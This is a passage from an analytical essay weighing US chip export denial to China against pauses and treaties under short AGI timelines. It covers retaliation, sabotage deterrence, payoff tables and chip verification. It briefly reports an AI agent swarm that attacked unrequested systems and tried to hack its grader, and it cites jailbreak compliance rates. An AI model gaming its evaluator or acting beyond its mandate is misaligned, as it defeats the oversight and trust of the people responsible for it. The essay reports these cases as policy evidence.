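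New mines and refineries outside China will reduce its leverage, but they take years to build. China can therefore retaliate most effectively in the next few years, when people who expect AGI soon most want denial to work.

The latest case is still unfolding. On November 17, 2026, the day after the US government issued the rule on rented chips, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but also asked for talks. Neither ministry specified any measures.

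Beijing had reasons to wait. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted that Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen and that a trade truce was due to end in January. If the bureau refuses licenses to many foreign data centers by the February 17 deadline, just after the truce expires, Beijing will have a stronger grievance and less to lose by acting on it.

### Espionage

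A company that cannot get enough chips to develop a model has more reason to steal one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it chose to. Copying the weights would save years of experiments, but the thief would still need chips to run the model for many users.

It is hard to show that denial increases spying, because China was spying before denial began. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit Chinese firms. They said he started in May 2022, five months before the first chip controls. More recently, Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reports that American officials have suspected a woman close to Jensen Huang of spying for China, which Beijing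 denies. Even if the suspicion were correct, that would not show that export controls caused the spying.

A rough calculation suggests how much extra theft would cancel the benefit of denial. Suppose the American lead is six months without denial and ten with it, and that a successful theft would cut either lead to one month. If the chance of theft is 20% without denial, the expected lead is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 months. Denial still lengthens the expected lead unless it raises the chance of theft above 56%. It probably would not raise the chance that much, since a Chinese spy agency would want the best American model either way. Better security at American companies would help under both policies.

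### Taiwan and TSMC

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims. Some critics of denial, including Ben Thompson of *Stratechery*, argue that denial makes an attack on TSMC more tempting. As long as Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle Nvidia chips, China loses some of its supply if TSMC's factories stop. If Washington had already cut off that supply, China would lose little additional compute in a blockade. Huawei would still have the chips that SMIC makes on the mainland, while American companies would lose most of their new chips.

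A blockade could greatly reduce the American lead. If American compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. With no new chips for a year, it would grow only threefold, which normally takes log(3) ÷ log(7.5) = 0.55 years. American developers would therefore end the year about five and a half months behind schedule, which is roughly their whole lead in public models. But a blockade, like chip denial, works slowly, and would do little to stop an AGI that was only months away, because the chips already in American data centers would keep running.

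Other analysts think Beijing's decision about Taiwan depends mainly on factors other than AI chips. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, and the two sides came close to war in the 1950s over islands near the Chinese coast. Chinese leaders have to consider whether their forces could take Taiwan, whether the United States would fight, and whether Taiwan is moving toward formal independence. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would reduce China's output by almost 17% in the first year. Access to AI chips is a small consideration by comparison. Chinese manufacturers would also still depend on Taiwan for the many ordinary chips that American controls do not cover.

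The second argument is stronger as long as Beijing sees AI as one important industry among others. The first becomes more serious if China's leaders come to believe that American AGI is a few years away and would permanently subordinate China, because they might then prefer even a ruinous war. Selling chips would not reliably reduce that risk, because Beijing has refused most H200s, which suggests that it does not want the dependence that is supposed to protect Taiwan.

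### The plan to deter AI dominance by sabotage

China could also attack American AI projects directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI capable of dominating it. The threatened power would start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks against power supplies or cooling systems, and finally strike the data centers with missiles.

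Knowing this, each government would hesitate to seize dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of revenge after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on a balance between the United States and China, but they also include restrictions on chips. Deterrence is meant for the two superpowers, which have a great deal to lose. Terrorists may not respond to threats, so governments have to keep dangerous AI away from them by tracking advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Both superpowers would benefit from that. The strategy also calls for staying competitive, in part by building chip factories in the United States so that the country depends less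 on Taiwan.

This supports denying China chips less than it first appears. Selling tracked chips to Alibaba while keeping them from terrorists would serve the main purpose of the restrictions. Denial may even weaken deterrence. A reply defending the strategy, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, said that countries are motivated to sabotage by the gap between their AI and a rival's, so they have less reason to attack if the gap stays small. By that logic, Beijing has more reason to sabotage American projects the further Washington holds China back.

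### Whether threats of sabotage would work

Critics doubt that either country could make the threat believable. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that in 2018 the United States suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

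Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that leading AI projects are easy to disrupt. They argue that these projects need huge data centers that are hard to hide or bury, that security at most companies is "remarkably lax", and that a powerful state could block the projects' chip supplies for months or years. This is a good argument that China could delay an American project, but a weaker one that China would accept the consequences of doing so.

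Another objection is that the threat of sabotage gives a determined country no reason to stop. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a government that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would still be useful. A racing country would have to spend money protecting its data centers, and its rivals could push it toward less alarming methods by reserving their worst threats for the riskiest methods.

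The most serious difficulty is knowing when to act. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could also mistake a large cloud computing project for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack it needlessly.

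Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs improving AI with no human researchers, which they think outsiders could recognize. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, leaving time to respond. They also argue that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their strategy.

Evidence from 2026 supports the critics on this point. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could not say for certain whether the company had doubled its pace by July. Full automation would be a bigger change than a doubling, but if it came gradually, a Chinese intelligence agency would have to detect it with much worse information.

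*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became nearly immune to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr recommends nearly the reverse, that the United States disperse and defend its own AI projects while promising not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race. If their approach worked, Washington could deny chips with less fear of sabotage, because Beijing would gain little from it.

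### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

How dangerous China's response would be depends on what its leaders expect from AI. Most public evidence suggests they put adoption first. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. Speaking to business leaders in Shenzhen on November 18, Xi praised AI for reaching "hundreds of trades and industries" and "millions of households".

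The Chinese government's refusal of most H200s is better evidence of what it expects from AGI than its leaders' statements are. A government that expected decisive AGI by 2029 would be very unlikely to turn the chips away, though China gave up less by refusing them while its companies could rent better chips abroad.

Some Chinese companies aim for AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that he wanted to go beyond AGI to superintelligence. A national race would also require the government to give these companies priority over its other aims. A secret state project is possible too, though it would need a large share of China's scarce chips.

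| Possible response | If Beijing is racing to AGI | If Beijing puts adoption first |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on rare earths | Likely soon, to force Washington to restore the chips | Likely, but as part of wider bargaining over trade |
| Espionage | Concentrated on the best models and how to train them | Continues, with more attention to chipmaking and industrial uses |
| Pressure on Taiwan | More dangerous, because stopping TSMC would slow an American AGI | Depends mainly on politics and military strength |
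| Sabotage of American AI projects | Plausible if China is falling behind and cannot catch up | Unlikely, because the risk far exceeds the gain |
| Replacing foreign chips | Continues, but may come too late | The main response |

Both ministries treated the November rule as a trade dispute, which fits the right-hand column. If that column is accurate, denial is less likely to provoke a crisis but also less urgent, because China is not racing to build AGI and so is not close to taking the lead. Denial might then help start a race by persuading Beijing that AGI is near and that Washington means to get there alone. Four years of controls have not visibly had that effect, but the risk is greater now because Chinese officials can see American restrictions tightening while AI speeds up AI research.

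## Comparing denial with a pause or an agreement with China

Premise 6 is that no other available policy does better than denial. The most serious alternative is for the United States and China to slow down together, and the case for it also assumes that AGI is a few years away. If AGI arrives before anyone can reliably make it do what its builders intend, the first country to build it would be unable to control it, so both countries would do better to slow down. The nearer AGI is, the less time researchers have to solve this problem, which they call alignment, and the more urgent a slowdown becomes.

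People who favor a pause and people who favor denial can therefore agree about premise 1. They disagree about premise 2, that whoever leads when AGI arrives gains a large and lasting advantage. Supporters of a pause think that a country gains nothing by being first if its AI escapes its control. An official who moves her AGI forecast from 2045 to 2029 has more reason to favor either policy, so to choose between them she also needs to estimate the chance of losing control.

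In his September essay, Amodei described an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, as today's models can. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of current agents, but it doesn't show how likely AGI is.

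### The risk at which slowing down beats winning

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that probability. Suppose American officials score the possible outcomes from 0 to 100:

- The United States builds AGI first and controls it: 100.
- Both countries slow down, and AGI arrives later with neither dominant: 70.
- China builds AGI first and controls it: 20.
- Whoever builds AGI loses control of it: 0.

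Suppose also that a shared slowdown cuts the chance of losing control by three-quarters, because researchers have more time. If a race carries a 40% risk and the United States is certain to win it, the United States scores 0.6 × 100 = 60. A shared slowdown carries a 10% risk and scores 0.9 × 70 = 63.

| Chance of losing control in a race | Race the US is certain to win | Race the US has an 80% chance of winning | Slowdown that both countries keep |
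|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 80 | 69 |
| 20% | 80 | 67 | 67 |
| 30% | 70 | 59 | 65 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| 60% | 40 | 34 | 60 |

If p is the risk in a race, certain victory and a shared slowdown are equally good when 100(1 − p) = 70(1 − p/4), which gives a p of about 36%. If the United States has only an 80% chance of winning, the slowdown is better once p exceeds about 21%.

These thresholds depend on the assumptions. If a slowdown only halved the risk, they would rise to 46% and 29%. Someone who did not much mind China having AGI too might score a shared slowdown at 90 instead of 70, and would then prefer it to certain victory at any risk above 13%.

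We can use the same numbers to work out when an agreement needs policing. Suppose Chinese officials score the outcomes in the same way, with the countries reversed, and could be sure of winning by secretly carrying on while the United States slowed down. If the risk were below 36%, they would gain by cheating. Above 36%, they would lose by it even if nobody was watching, because a victory with that much risk of disaster is worth less to them than the slowdown. Between 21% and 36%, American officials should want an agreement but can't rely on China to keep it.

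China's incentive to cheat depends on how high Chinese officials believe the risk is. If they put it at 5%, they would have reason to cheat however high it really was. Suppose American officials put it at 40% and fear that Chinese officials put it lower. An agreement is still better than the race if the chance of successful Chinese cheating is below about 25%. That threshold falls to 12% at a risk of 30% and rises to 50% at a risk of 60%, so the more dangerous AGI is, the less reliable inspections have to be.

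The table uses the same risk whoever wins, but Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that the risks are equal. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a well-known trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results are mostly about misuse by people, though, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still escape its developer's control.

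### Proposals to halt AI or slow it down

Advocates of an international halt put the risk far above 36%. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In the table, a risk near 100% makes racing almost worthless. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The licensing threshold in the November 2026 rule, about 760 H200s, is nearly a hundred times as high. They also want the limits to apply to American companies, which could keep developing AI under chip denial.

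The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is much more cautious. Its 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, so someone who favors chip denial could sign the statement without contradiction.

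Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

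At the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he added, "we would stop". He proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

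A week later he seemed to go further, writing that "we should do it" if a pause was truly global and verifiable and included China, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because his main objection to a pause is that China would carry on, and a verified global pause would remove that objection. But he thought the chances of getting one, and especially of keeping it in place for long, were "very low".

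AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he considers another outcome more likely. Democracies would slow China down with export controls and better security, while China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's rule. Denial would then achieve part of what a treaty would, because the United States could slow down without China overtaking it. But this scenario requires China to restrain itself without any promise from the United States.

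Amodei's critics disagree about what his approach lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but called even the safety standards that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a group of democracies cannot govern a danger that crosses every border. The institute wants the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability, and a body with wider legitimacy to restrict the most dangerous systems.

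Others think the two countries can't reach an agreement. President Trump has rejected calls for a pause, saying it would give China an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that two governments that feared superintelligence would also believe that falling a few months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same.

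That argument is persuasive if both governments think the risk of losing control is below about 36%. It is weaker if they come to think the risk is higher, because breaking the agreement would then look like a mistake.

### Using chips to check a pause

A government has a reasonable chance of finding a rival's chips when there are tens of thousands of them, though it can't see the rival's new algorithms. The chips come from a handful of factories and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through its chips. Plans to verify a pause use the same idea. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, from the newsletter amodo, argues that such methods would let both countries slow down "without having to naively trust one another".

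A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Sellers would report every delivery, and owners would report every resale. This would be fairly easy for new Nvidia chips, since American exporters already report some shipments monthly. But smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and nobody has a list of those. Even the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers could in principle repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run of 2.8 million chip-hours in 56 hours, if all were about as fast as an H100. A registry would also need sales records from Huawei and production records from SMIC.

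Site inspections would catch some of the chips that a registry missed. Epoch AI has already used commercial satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Inspectors could visit such a site, count the chips and compare the total with the registry. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips were being used for. If both countries switched off all their data centers, satellite images could show that the buildings had gone cold, but hundreds of millions of people would lose services they use. Pausing only training would keep those services running, but inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult, because a model learning by trial and error spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers.

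On-chip reporting could solve that problem. The simplest version is a meter that counts calculations. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a more informative version, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would later hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the record matched the snapshots. A secret training run would leave snapshots that matched no declared run. The hardware would have to resist tampering by a government that owned the chips and could take them apart.

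| Method | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Sales records, export licenses, some monthly reports | Smuggled chips, Chinese production, a shared register | Perhaps a year for new chips, longer for old ones |
| Site inspection | Satellite images, experience from nuclear treaties | Consent, trained inspectors, a way to tell training from use | Perhaps 6 to 12 months after an agreement |
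| Cloud billing records | Detailed records at cloud companies | Access for a foreign inspector, records for private data centers | Months, where companies cooperate |
| On-chip reporting | Optional Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location | Tamper-resistant meters on most chips | Until 2032 to 2034 |

The dates for on-chip reporting follow from the estimates Ansari cites, and the other times are rough guesses. If AGI would otherwise arrive at the end of 2029, tamper-resistant meters would be at least two and a half years late, so a pause would have to rely on registries, inspections and spies for its first years.

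Better algorithms would also weaken any limit based on chips. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 370 after three years to prevent someone from training the same model. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers could run fewer large experiments, but the limit would still have to fall.

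Amodei's latest proposal is harder to verify than a limit on chips. In September he had suggested that the government could slow frontier AI development by either limiting the compute that companies use for research or blocking models that become too capable before their safeguards are ready. Parekh reports that he now prefers blocking models, because it rewards companies for making them safer. This makes sense within the United States, where an agency could test the models. To apply it to China, American inspectors would need access to secret Chinese models, and Chinese inspectors would ask for the same access to American ones.

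### Whether denial makes an agreement easier

Denial could help with an agreement by giving American companies room to slow down first. In the earlier example, a ban on imports and new rentals set China back by four to five months after two to four years. Suppose the law required a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new generation of models and there were two generations a year. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, which is an upper limit, American developers would lose four to six months a year. China's setback would offset about one year of these delays, and the 12-month lead at the bottom of Anthropic's hoped-for range would offset two or three years. But the United States would give up the military or commercial advantage of any months it used for caution.

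Denial also gives the United States something to trade. Washington could offer China advanced chips, fitted with meters, in return for inspections. The offer would be less useful than it seems if Beijing did not want the chips, and Beijing has already refused most of the H200s. It might want newer chips more. But an official who supports denial because she accepts premise 2 would be reluctant to sell them, and Beijing would have little reason to bargain over a restriction that Washington never meant to lift.

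Denial would leave fewer chips to count, which people often cite as an advantage, but more of China's supply would then be smuggled or made domestically, and those chips are harder to track. Under the January 2026 terms, every H200 sold to China would have had a known buyer. Smuggled chips have no reliable record, and only Chinese companies know exactly how many Ascend chips they have made. An inspector may therefore have less trouble with 900,000 licensed chips than with 200,000 hidden ones.

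Opponents of denial fear that it will push China into building a supply chain that no treaty can monitor. This concern is serious over ten years but matters less before 2030, because SMIC's advanced factories are few, large and well known, and inspectors could watch them if China agreed. Beijing was also replacing foreign chips before the controls began, and it continued even when Washington offered to sell it chips.

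The loss of trust is harder to estimate, but the payoff table shows roughly how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit of denial. Suppose the risk of losing control is 40% and denial raises the American chance of winning from 80% to 90%. Racing then scores 55 with denial and 50 without it, while a kept agreement scores 63. If denial made an agreement impossible, which is the worst case for denial, giving it up would be worthwhile only if that raised the chance of a kept agreement above 38%. If the risk of losing control is 60%, a 12% chance would be enough. Someone who expects disaster from a race should therefore give up denial for a fairly small chance of a treaty, if she has to choose between them.

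Anthropic argues that the prospects for productive engagement with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It reasons that a close race makes companies rush and governments reluctant to regulate, while a lead gives the United States more influence over how China treats safety. The first point, about American behavior, seems right. But for the second, Anthropic's paper gives no example of a rival that accepted limits because it was far behind.

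The history of arms control offers mixed support. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In January 1964, when the United States had far more nuclear missiles and bombers, President Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their numbers. The Soviet Union refused again, since a freeze would have kept it behind. Talks on limiting missiles began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up, and produced an agreement in 1972.

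Other cases support seeking a lead to bargain with. At the Washington naval conference of 1921, the United States was building a fleet that Britain and Japan could hardly afford to match. It offered to scrap many of the unfinished ships, and all three countries accepted limits within three months. In 1983, the United States began to place new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Four years later, both countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of that kind.

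In both successful cases, the United States gained leverage from weapons it was willing to give up. It also offered its rivals equality or near-equality, though Japan got a smaller fleet and resented it. A handful of cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that China is unlikely to sign a treaty that preserves a 12-to-24-month American lead. A lead might help persuade China to negotiate if Washington were prepared to trade some of it away.

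### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments talked about AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a new AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange planned for November. The White House called this dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

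The incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company on its own, because Washington could quickly tell Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. But the channel would not slow AI development. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

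Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it is unclear what these are. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), both leaders called for cooperation, but the account included no specific safety mechanism. The same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

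The clearest result was an understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version would let an AI choose targets once a person had started the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding goes further than a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither one limits how fast anyone builds AI.

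The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The meeting still went ahead and produced an understanding on military AI, which is evidence that tighter chip controls do not automatically end talks about AI safety. But the understanding required China to give up very little and included no inspections. A treaty that opened Chinese data centers to Americans would need much more trust. Three days was also too short for Beijing to decide how to retaliate. The sequence doesn't show that pressure helped either, because the governments had agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel in September, when Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad without the new limits.

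China's reply to Amodei in December was similarly ambiguous. Asked about his comments, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework to keep AI "safe, reliable and under control", according to The News International. She neither accepted nor rejected a pause. China would plausibly be interested in a shared slowdown because it is behind and has more to gain from one than the United States does. American officials will also suspect that it wants time to catch up. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

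### How long an agreement would take

Chip controls can come too late for a short timeline, and so can a treaty. Earlier arms control agreements took very different amounts of time to negotiate:

| Agreement | Time from the start of talks to signature |
|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | 3 months |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons, 2010 | 1 year |
| First limits on long-range missiles (SALT I), 1972 | 2.5 years |
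| Partial ban on nuclear tests, 1963 | Nearly 5 years |
| Ban on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 6 years |

New START took little time to negotiate, partly because it replaced an earlier treaty that had taken nine years. An AI treaty would have no such predecessor, and its negotiators would have to agree on what counts as training before they could limit it.

A chip rule can be adopted faster than a treaty. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after the government announced it, though replacing the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had taken eighteen months. But once adopted, a new rule on rented or finished chips takes 9 to 30 months to make Chinese models weaker, while a pause slows both countries' models as soon as developers stop their training runs. If AGI would otherwise arrive in three years, a treaty that took as long as SALT I would take effect six months before then, no later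 than the slowest of those chip rules. If AGI is a year away, a treaty on the usual schedule would come too late.

Governments can pause much faster without a treaty. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each halted nuclear tests while they negotiated. The halt lasted almost three years, longer than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The halt ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing and exploded a bomb within days. An informal AI pause could end just as suddenly, and a country that had kept its chips and research teams ready would gain the most.

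Recent American decisions show that a domestic stop can happen quickly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September and that Anthropic has delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. If every American developer accepted a six-week delay and Chinese developers did not, the American lead in public models would shrink by a quarter to a half.

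As of December 2026, premise 6 holds against a negotiated pause mainly because neither government has offered one. If the risk of losing control of AI is high enough, denial would clearly not be better than an agreement that both countries kept. Washington could start building a chip registry, training inspectors and paying for tamper-resistant meters now, while keeping its export controls. This would cost little compared with the chip sales at stake, and it would shorten the wait for an agreement if Beijing became willing to negotiate.

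## Choosing a chip policy when the date of AGI is uncertain

An official who decides on chip exports today doesn't know when AGI will arrive, and if she waits until the date is clear, most controls will come too late. She can instead work out how likely early AGI has to be for denying chips to be better than selling them. Jake Sullivan described a similar approach in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. As national security adviser, he took seriously "the possibility" of transformative AI within a couple of years, though he did not think it was certain to arrive even by 2030.

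### The probability at which denial beats sales

Suppose AGI arrives either soon, meaning within five years, or late. Four quantities then matter:

- p is the chance that AGI arrives soon.
- V is the gain to the United States if denial secures the American lead.
- q is the chance that denial does so in time.
- C is the cost of denial if AGI arrives late, mainly lost revenue and lost influence over Chinese developers.

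Compared with selling, denial has an expected gain of p × qV and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The gain exceeds the cost when p > C/(qV + C).

The numbers below are illustrative. Let V be 10 and C be 1, so that securing the lead is worth ten times what denial would cost if AGI came late.

| Chance that denial works in time (q) | Denial beats sales if the chance of early AGI is above |
|---|---|
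| 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 67% |

Two people can therefore disagree about chip policy for reasons that have little to do with when they expect AGI. Suppose one analyst gives early AGI a 60% chance but thinks denial has only a 5% chance of working because of smuggling and stockpiles. He should favor sales, because 60% is below his threshold of 67%. Another analyst gives early AGI only a 15% chance but is 80% confident that denial would work. Her threshold is 11%, so she should favor denial.

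Some supporters of tight controls put V very high. Winter-Levy describes them as reasoning that if sudden breakthroughs are near, any measure that holds a rival back, "however briefly, may be worth trying". If V is 1,000, denial with a 1% chance of working beats sales once early AGI is more than 9% likely. But a prize that large would justify almost any policy with a small chance of securing it, and some of those policies conflict with denial. It would also give China more reason to fight back.

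C could also be zero or negative, if denying chips to Chinese hackers and the Chinese military is worth more than the lost sales even without AGI. Denial would then be better at any p, as long as it did no great harm in the early case. Sullivan seems to hold this view. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he writes that the technology contest with China "has no end date", but he still calls relaxing the controls on advanced computing a voluntary surrender of one of America's most decisive advantages.

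### When denial does harm of its own

If AGI comes soon, denial might also do harm by provoking a conflict with China or ruining the chance of an agreement. The formula so far leaves this out, since it only covers cases where denial helps or does nothing. Let X be that harm. Denial is then worth p(qV − X) − (1 − p)C compared with sales.

If X is smaller than qV, the threshold rises to C/(qV − X + C). For example, if qV is 3 and C is 1, the threshold rises from 25% to 33% when X is 1, and to 50% when X is 2. If X is larger than qV, denial is worse than sales at every value of p.

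| Harm in the early case (X) | Value of denial if p is 20% | If p is 50% | If p is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.8 |

When X is 4, denial loses one point whether AGI comes soon or late, so the forecast makes no difference. When X is 5, denial gets worse as early AGI becomes more likely. A short timeline gives more weight to denial's effects before AGI, which can be good or bad. An official whose estimate of p rises from 20% to 80% has more reason to get qV and X right, but she can't choose a policy from the new estimate alone.

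Estimates of q and X should usually rise and fall together. In an interview with Sullivan, Nathan Labenz compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan replied that people who make this comparison also tend to say the controls don't work, and he saw "a pretty deep tension" between the two claims. A country has little reason to start a war over a restriction that barely hurts it. Both claims could still be true, because Beijing might retaliate against a policy that it wrongly expected to work or took as evidence of hostile plans.

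### Why the shortest timelines can weaken the case

The two-case formula treats AGI in six months and AGI in four years alike, but denial has a much better chance of helping in the second case, because controls take time to reduce China's compute and Chinese factories eventually make up for some of what it loses. Suppose q is 0.1 if AGI arrives within a year, 0.5 if it arrives in one to five years, and 0.15 if it arrives later. A person's average q depends on how she spreads her probability over those periods:

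| Timeline | Within a year | One to five years | Later | Average q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.265 |
| Short | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Long | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.235 |

For the first person, the average is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.265. She expects AGI sooner than the second person but should expect less from a new ban. With V at 10, denial gains her 2.65 points on average and him 3.5. Denial also loses 1 point if AGI takes more than five years, which lowers her average to 2.55 and his to 3.3. The person with the long timeline ends up with 1.65, mostly because he is much more likely to lose that point.

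All three would still choose denial on these numbers. But if denial also did an expected 3 points of harm regardless of when AGI arrives, only the person with the short timeline would choose it.

Waiting for better evidence about the date also lowers q, so there is reason to decide early, whichever policy is right. If AGI is 18 months away, a ban that begins today has a 0.5 chance of working, but one that begins in a year has only a 0.1 chance.

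### Eight possible worlds and the export controls in each

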